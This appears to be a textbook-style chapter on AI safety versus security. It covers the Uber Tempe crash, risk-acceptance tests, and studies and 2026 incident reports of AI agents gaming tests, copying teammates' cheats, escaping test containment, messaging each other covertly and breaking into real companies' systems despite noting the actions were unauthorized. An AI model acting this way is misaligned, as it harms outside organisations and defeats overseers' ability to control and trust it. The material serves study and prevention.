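A system can cause unintended harm when people don't use it the way its design assumes. Hoffmann describes a case from the United Kingdom, where many immigrants had to pass an English test. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take the test for them. To guard against mistakes, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and the reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid. The government then cancelled visas and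 began deportations. Hoffmann's likely explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is. The software was plainly faulty too, but the safeguard failed because the reviewers didn't behave as the design assumed.

### How reward hacking spreads among agents

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this affects cheating. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About four in five ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

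Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code tailored to the tests and told any agent that could not complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of what their teammates had submitted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. All the agents had read the rule against cheating, but those given the extra sentence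 also knew how their code would be checked, and many aimed to pass that check.

Seeing another agent cheat had a larger effect. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat "rejected" only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as both permission and a worked example, and that a rejected cheat still serves as an example.

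The habit carried over to new work within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Differences between problems may explain part of that gap, since none of the 3,055 agents on another problem cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but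 82% copied one that the record had already accepted.

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against ranking models in general, because in another 2026 experiment an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents. It adds that the strength of the effect is unclear, because those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

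The most useful result for a safety team is that the same model with the same rule can go from rarely cheating to almost always cheating, depending on what its teammates have done. A company that tests one agent at a time would not see this. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after the work passes tests that the agents cannot see.

### Does less unintended behaviour mean less harm?

None of the cheating in these experiments hurt anyone. To get from "unintended" to "unsafe" takes a further argument, which neither Amodei and colleagues nor CSET spell out. It would have to go roughly like this:

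1. Designers do not want their systems to cause harm.
2. So when a system causes harm, it is doing something its designers did not intend.
3. Researchers can find the causes of unintended behaviour and remove them.
4. Removing those causes does not create as much harm somewhere else.
5. Therefore, reducing unintended behaviour reduces harm.

The first premise is true of most designers but not all. Some companies sell "nudify" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and armies buy weapons that use AI to find targets. The third premise has some support, since Vaid could raise or lower the rate of cheating by changing a sentence or a label. The fourth is often true, but engineers have to check it in each case, because a measure that stops one kind of mistake can make another more likely.

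Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. It does not follow from the first, because a person can want to avoid harm and still ask for something harmful.

### When the intention itself is the problem

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes this objection most directly in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which separates system requirements from safety, two concepts that AI researchers often merge. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intention or needs. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings. An engineer who has established that a system meets its requirements still has to ask what harm it could do while meeting them.

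Khlaaf applies this to *value alignment*, the project of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour match human values. On her account, following certain values is one more requirement for a system to meet. A perfectly aligned system does what some people wanted and may still hurt others. She argues that developers who treat alignment as safety have been able to "abdicate safety" by showing only that their system does what they intended.

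The lead pipes fit Khlaaf's argument, since more testing of the controller against its target would only have confirmed that it worked. Her sources of danger include both the intention itself and unintended behaviour, where an attempt to carry out the intention fails.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a related conclusion from accidents that did not involve machine learning. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that accidents can happen even when every component works. Her main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the lander crashed.

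The legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to a *component failure accident*, in which something breaks. In engineering, a part fails when it does not perform its intended function, so a part that meets a bad requirement can cause a disaster without failing. In her example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, but we would not say the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Making each part more reliable does not prevent such accidents.

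Leveson's point is narrower than Khlaaf's. Nobody at NASA wanted the engines to stop in mid-air, so the lander's behaviour was unintended even though each part behaved as intended. An engineer who checked each part against its specification would miss this, but could still catch it by checking the whole mission against its purpose. The harm from the lead pipes is harder to catch because the whole plant worked as designed.

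### Can designers simply intend no harm?

A defender of the original definitions could reply that the engineers at the water plant also intended not to poison anyone. If that counts as part of their intentions, the lead was unintended, and so is every other harm that a well-meaning designer's system causes.

This saves the second premise, but "unintended" now adds little to the definition. CSET's phrase would mean that AI safety looks for the causes of behaviour that is harmful or otherwise unwanted, and to apply it, an engineer must already know what counts as harm. If the answer comes from an independent list, such as the one in Guide 51, the definition is not circular, but the list determines what is harmful and the word "unintended" only adds some harmless faults. If harm means whatever the designer wanted to avoid, the definition is circular, because the behaviour is unsafe because it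 was unintended and unintended because it is unsafe. A designer who had never thought about lead could then say that it was outside both the intention and the list of harms.

Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) avoids this circularity by defining safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and letting the system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. At the water plant, the stakeholders would include residents of the old quarter.

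A general wish to harm nobody is also too vague for an engineer to test. *Engineering a Safer World* describes two safety rules for automatic train doors. The doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, so that nobody falls out. They must also open anywhere in an emergency, so that people can escape. The wish to harm nobody supports both rules but does not settle which should take priority when a train stops in a tunnel and smoke may be coming from the next carriage. Whichever rule the designers favour, the doors may injure someone while working exactly as intended. Khlaaf similarly argues that even when designers write the avoidance of harm into the specification, they still need a risk assessment, because complex systems create dangers that their designers never explored.

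Unintended behaviour and unsafe behaviour are therefore best treated as separate ideas. The table sorts four real cases by whether the system did what its designer wanted and whether it caused harm.

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | "Nudify" apps make sexual images of people without their consent | Claude Opus 5.5 reports a faulty test and does not cheat |
| **Unintended** | A program in Arkansas wrongly cuts disabled people's hours of home care | DeepMind's agents get false proofs past a checker |

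The Arkansas program that Hoffmann describes mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. The DeepMind case harmed nobody outside the experiment, but is worth studying because the same trick would be dangerous if people relied on the checker to approve safety-critical software.

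The apps are an easy case of intended harm, because causing harm is their purpose. More often, the behaviour is intended but the harm is not. Hoffmann calls this *integration harm* and gives the example of Amazon's search engine, which is designed to show customers popular and relevant products. An audit found that searches about vaccines listed misleading products above accurate ones. Hoffmann classifies this as unintentional because nobody wanted the harm. CSET's definition refers to unintended *behaviour*, and the search engine was behaving as designed, so the same case can count as unintended harm but intended behaviour.

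### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's own data. The board investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame.

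| Seconds before impact | What the system took the woman to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, switching several times | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
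| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman steadily crossing the road as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. The company knew that people did this, since it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them.

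The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back from braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this second began, and the car travelled nearly 19 metres during it. Even after the second ended, the system did not brake hard, because its rules allowed emergency braking only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

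Besides the one-second delay, Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Starting from zero, the system would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left when it recognised the emergency. Removing the delay alone would probably have made the impact slower without preventing it.

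The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

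That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had not prepared for this. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second employee from each car, partly to run more cars.

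The next table sorts these causes by what Uber meant to happen.

| Cause | Did Uber intend it? |
|---|---|
| The system kept changing its classification of the woman | No |
| It discarded her past positions at each change | Yes, as a general rule, but not this result |
| It did not expect people to cross away from crossings | It worked as built, but the design left something out |
| It held back from braking for one second | Yes |
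| It would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Yes |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Yes |
| One employee was in the car, not two | Yes |
| The operator was looking at her phone | No, company rules forbade it |

The unstable classification reflects a gap between specification and learned behaviour, and the operator's inattention reflects a gap between design and use. The failure to account for jaywalking reflects a gap between purpose and specification, since Uber wanted a car that could cope with city streets, where jaywalking is common. Uber deliberately chose the delay, the braking rule, the disabling of Volvo's system and the use of a single operator. A search for unintended behaviour would not have flagged any of these choices, although nobody at Uber wanted the crash.

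The delay also shows how the fourth premise can fail. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. This was a sensible worry, since other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, though their own inattention may explain many of those crashes. But the delay, which was meant to prevent one kind of unintended behaviour, left the car less able to brake when it had to.

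Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It had removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a crash and let the braking build up four times as fast. The system now kept track of an object's past positions and accounted for people crossing anywhere. Uber worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking on, and it put a second employee back in each car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version of the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car from hitting her.

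## How safety differs from security, and where the two meet

Nobody at Uber meant to hurt the woman in Tempe. If a hacker had steered the car into her, her injuries would have been the same, but many engineers would have called it a security failure. Some engineers distinguish safety from security by intent, so that safety deals with accidents and security with deliberate harm. Others go by direction, so that safety protects the world from the system and security protects the system from the world. The two definitions classify many everyday cases the same way but differ on some important ones involving AI.

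### Drawing the line by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Habli similarly classes unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. Malice matters because people sometimes cause harm on purpose for good reasons, as a surgeon does when cutting into a patient.

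Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows the message has changed. With a 32-bit checksum, he will miss about one in 4.3 billion (2³²) randomly scrambled messages. But the checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can intercept the message, change the text and send it on with a new checksum without Bob noticing. To stop her, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key she shares only with Bob.

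Unlike noise, Eve adapts to Bob's check. This is a good reason to separate accidents from attacks, because estimates that work for accidents can be badly wrong for attacks. Accidents at the water plant caused an estimated 0.002 harmful episodes a year, because the alarm and the operator catch most overdoses. An intruder who controlled the plant could silence the alarm and order the overdose at breakfast, so nearly every attack would harm someone. Even one successful attack a century would cause 0.01 harmful episodes a year, five times as many as the accidents. The once-a-century figure would also be hard to defend, because it depends on what somebody decides to do.

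### Drawing the line by direction

Khlaaf defines safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security as keeping the surroundings from harming the system. In practice, security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system's information, so that outsiders can't read it, nobody can tamper with it, and the people who need it can use it. She describes the threats as "often" adversarial, which allows for unintentional ones, such as a flood in a server room.

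Khlaaf argues that the distinction determines which methods engineers should use. Security specialists use threat modelling, which examines how someone might attack a system and where it is weak. Some AI researchers have proposed using its scores to rank the harms a model might cause. Khlaaf objects that these scores are subjective and were made for ranking weaknesses in a system, so they are a poor guide to the harm the system does to others.

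Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful outputs from a model and later updating the model. Khlaaf classes this as safety work, since it explores what the model could do to other people, and thinks "stress testing" would be a better name. A customer who hears that a company has red-teamed its model may wrongly assume the company has tested its defences.

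### Where the two definitions disagree

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour, and it tells them, though nobody has hacked it. This is a security problem if we classify problems by intent, because the user means to do harm. It is a safety problem if we classify them by the direction of the danger, which runs from the chatbot to the neighbour.

For chatbots, Lin and colleagues list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing deliberate misuse under security. This division is hard to apply when the same question can come from people with different intentions. A worried parent and a poisoner can both ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The same answer would raise a safety question in one conversation and a security question in the other, and the chatbot often can't tell which conversation it is in. Their formal definition of security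 doesn't clearly cover the poisoner, since it concerns attacks on the system's own data, algorithms or operations, and the poisoner is only asking a question.

The table applies both definitions to six cases.

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor makes the controller overdose the town's water | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model but harms nobody with it | Security | Security |
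| A chatbot that nobody has hacked advises a poisoner | Security | Safety |
| A company sells an app that makes fake sexual images of real people | Security | Safety |
| A flood puts a model's computers out of action | Safety | Security |
| An intruder takes over the controller and overdoses the town's water | Security | Both |

Classifying by intent would make the app a security problem because its makers and users mean to do harm, but the app works as designed, and better defences against hackers would help nobody. Direction is also more useful in the case of the water plant, where security staff have to keep intruders out and safety engineers have to limit what the pump can deliver if one gets in. Direction is therefore the better guide for dividing up work. Intent is still useful for choosing the assumptions behind a test, because a safeguard that works against accidents may fail against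 someone trying to defeat it.

### How each depends on the other

An attack on the water plant's controller would create a hazard for the town. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* allows for this by adding two notes to Guide 51's definition of a hazard. Under these notes, cyber threats and weaknesses can cause a hazard, and a cyber threat can itself be a hazard. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional, according to another note. A supplier that follows the draft must therefore consider deliberate attacks and misuse as well as accidents and honest mistakes.

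Khlaaf likewise treats a threat as a possible type of hazard, and recommends threat modelling as one part of a wider safety assessment. This approach makes sense where harm to people is the main concern, but it works less well for a loss such as the theft of a model, which may ruin its owner without endangering anyone.

Safety problems can also weaken security. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts its inputs too readily. Attackers can exploit this through *prompt injection*, planting instructions in text the model will read. Even a good safety measure can give attackers a way in. Suppose the water plant's supplier adds a remote link so that its engineers can stop the dosing pump if the controller goes wrong. Anyone who breaks into the link can stop the pump too, and acidic water will then corrode the pipes. Lin and colleagues warn that an emergency shutdown needs protection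 of its own, or it becomes a single point of failure.

Other trade-offs between safety and security are harder to resolve with better security measures. Information about how a model reaches its decisions helps engineers find faults, but it can also help attackers find weaknesses. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital that trained its diagnostic tool this way might prevent a rare attack but get more routine diagnoses wrong.

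### The safeguard that stopped the investigators

A fire door is the classic example of a conflict between safety and security, because it has to let people out in an emergency and keep burglars out the rest of the time. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a newer example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents had broken into its systems, and the conflict arose when its staff wanted to find out what the agents had done.

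The agents' activity had left a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many to read quickly, so the staff sent it to leading commercial AI models for analysis. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails against criminal hacking blocked the requests.

The guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An investigator may submit malicious code to find out what it did, and an attacker may submit the same code to improve it. If a filter checks only the code, any setting strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop the investigator.

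Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). They finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model on the company's own computers also kept the passwords and other credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, but it advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

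A filter with information about who is asking can treat the two users differently. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI (2026) later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Such a programme helps most if a company joins before it needs help, since checking an applicant takes time. It also creates trusted accounts that need protection, because a criminal who steals one gets the same access.

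### Analysing safety and security together

William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a joint method for safety and security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson developed for accidents in which no single part fails. Khlaaf also recommends the original method for dangers that arise when the parts of a complex system interact.

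The analysts first agree with the system's stakeholders on which losses to prevent, such as the poisoning of the town. They then identify the conditions that could lead to each loss, such as water with too much caustic soda entering the mains. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls the system. At the water plant, the controller sends commands to the pump and receives readings from the sensors, and the operator can overrule the controller. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for how each of these dangers could arise.

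The analysis first considers attackers at this last step. The controller may order an overdose because a sensor has drifted or because an intruder has falsified the reading, and in both cases it is acting on wrong information about the water. Young and Leveson cite Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by making them spin at the wrong speeds. The plant needed to ensure that a centrifuge never spun too fast, whether the command came from a saboteur or a careless operator. A mechanical speed limiter could do this without anyone having to predict who might attack. At the water plant, the equivalent is a pump too small to deliver a harmful dose.

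Security teams often start with a list of likely attackers and known weaknesses, and try to block each one. Young and Leveson start with the losses to be prevented and ask which limits must hold even if somebody gets in. Safety and security staff also work from the same diagram, so both would see that intruders could use the supplier's remote link to stop the pump, just as engineers can.

The method doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and it still needs people who think like attackers to notice that the same intruder could falsify the sensor and silence the alarm. The method also protects only against losses that people have thought to list. In 2026, several AI companies learned that a test in which an AI model attacks made-up companies can put people at risk, even though it may seem safe.

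### The 2026 test incidents

AI companies test their models' hacking ability to decide which safeguards the models need. In a common test, called a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI and Anthropic run such tests without some of the safeguards that protect their public products, to measure what the model itself can do. This makes it especially important to keep the model away from real targets.

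Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. The instructions also put no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An unreleased research model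 broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It reached two of the three organisations whose systems the models had entered, and neither had noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

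In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. In September Anthropic changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, blaming recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

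The new judgement came partly from rerunning the models from points in the original records. Adding clues that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence without the earlier context. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

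OpenAI had tried harder to contain its models. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents had to attack a given piece of software and retrieve a flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet themselves. They were also supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages through the service and began working together.

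Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for the answers at Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, but none of these actions improved their scores.

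OpenAI called the agents' behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It also criticised its own precautions. It had not run its monitoring system on these tests, though it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

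Meta's incident also happened during a test by Irregular. According to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta compared the model's behaviour to the cases other companies had reported and promised a full account. A source familiar with the matter told CNN (2026) of a rare "issue in the setup".

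It is less clear how much damage Meta's model did. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses AI to summarize news reports, and two of its entries on this incident disagree. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts changes to the other company's systems as harm to property and disruption of its operations. According to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred.

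Google confirmed its own case in September. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May, again during a test by Irregular, but apparently took no information. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the incident to a mistake in the testing partner's set-up. Anthropic, Meta and Google had therefore all relied on the same firm to contain their models. A single mistake by a shared supplier can affect all its clients, just as one faulty sensor can cause both a controller and the alarm meant to check it to fail.

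### Safety failures or security breaches?

Hugging Face's first public notice described an intrusion by an "attacker", and the company reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face had suffered a real break-in even though no person had meant to attack it.

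Going by intent, this was a safety incident, because it involved none of the adversaries that Lin and colleagues list: hackers, criminal organisations, agents of a state and malicious insiders. Yet Hugging Face had to close the same gaps, rebuild the same machines and replace the same credentials as after a criminal attack. At first, it didn't know who was behind the intrusion or what they wanted. Defenders in this position can't wait to learn the motive before deciding whether they have a security problem. Motive matters more afterwards, when the police and the courts decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

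The agents' behavior is hard to call malice in Habli's sense, because they were after test answers and the damage was a by-product. Someone could still argue that the agents themselves had malicious intent. One wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but it carried on. Another held back until a fellow agent told it to go ahead. However, written reasoning is weak evidence of what a model believes. Anthropic regretted relying on it in July, when it accepted that its models thought they were in a simulation largely because they had said so.

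If we classify by the direction of harm, the answer depends on which system we mean. OpenAI had a safety failure because its agents harmed their surroundings, while Hugging Face had a security failure because its platform was harmed from outside. Both descriptions are correct, and each identifies a problem for one company to fix. The attack on the research cluster inside OpenAI is harder to classify, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers at the time. If the system is the agents and their test environment, the cluster is part of the surroundings and this was another safety failure. If the system is OpenAI's whole network, the agents and the cluster were both inside it, so neither direction fits.

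An incident classed as a safety failure may still need a security remedy. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established cybersecurity principles still determine how such cases turn out. If he is right, a safety failure at OpenAI needed a security remedy. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the AI companies had not been watching their models in real time.

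Containment is not enough, however, when a model needs the internet for its work. The model must also avoid unauthorised actions while using it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took such actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the cause was not a connection left open by mistake.

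Young and Leveson's method would cover both kinds of remedy in one analysis. The loss to prevent is damage to outsiders, and one command that could cause it is starting a test while the network is open. Anthropic and Irregular gave that command because both believed the network was closed, much as the water plant's controller acted on a faulty sensor reading. An automatic check of the connection before each run would have corrected the mistake. OpenAI would also have had to consider what happens when the agents try to get around the controls.

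A letter about Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asks for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. A separate question is whether existing law required the companies to report the incidents.

### The institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but this was hard to reconcile with the new limits, since the institute had earlier listed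 systemic discrimination among its concerns. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which is part of NIST, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer hold innovators back. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In March 2025 *Wired* had already reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside partners. One researcher told the magazine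 that algorithms that discriminate against ordinary users might now go unchecked.

Neither definition of security matches the work that the two governments described. Stopping a model from helping someone build a chemical weapon counts as security if security means preventing deliberate harm, but as safety if security means protecting the system from outside harm. Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the British institute's own test were a safety failure under both definitions.

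## How much risk is acceptable, and how it can be shown

Every useful system carries some risk, so an AI safety or security institute has to decide how much to allow. The earlier estimate was that the controller at the water plant would burn fifty people once in five hundred years. Engineers can check that figure, but whether the town should accept the risk also depends on what the residents get in return and what a safer plant would cost.

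### Four tests

The simplest test is a fixed numerical limit. Behrens and Özcan describe how nuclear regulators use one in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. American operators must keep the estimated yearly risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000, and of a large radioactive release below one in a million. France's limit for core damage is one in 100,000. A fixed limit applies equally to every operator, and outsiders can check the result against it. But the tenfold gap between the two countries reflects a difference in judgement, since the physics is the same in both. An operator just under the limit also has no reason to make further improvements, even cheap ones.

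Britain relies more on reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, takes the idea from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway gave way. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A precaution is therefore compulsory even if these somewhat outweigh its benefit. HSE sets no fixed ratio for "grossly", so applying the test requires expert judgement and often means putting a monetary value on an injury.

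HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also suggests that a workplace should not expose any member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies mainly to risks between these two figures.

A third test compares the new system with whatever it replaces, often a person. The main argument for it is that the old system goes on hurting people while everyone waits for a perfect one. The result depends heavily on which person is chosen for the comparison. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The test also can't be used for a task that nobody did before.

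Article 9 of the EU's AI Act takes a fourth approach. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure or point of comparison for judging what is acceptable. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost.

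### One plant, four answers

The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in water supply, so Article 9 could cover the plant's controller. The invented figures below show how the four tests can give different results for the controller.

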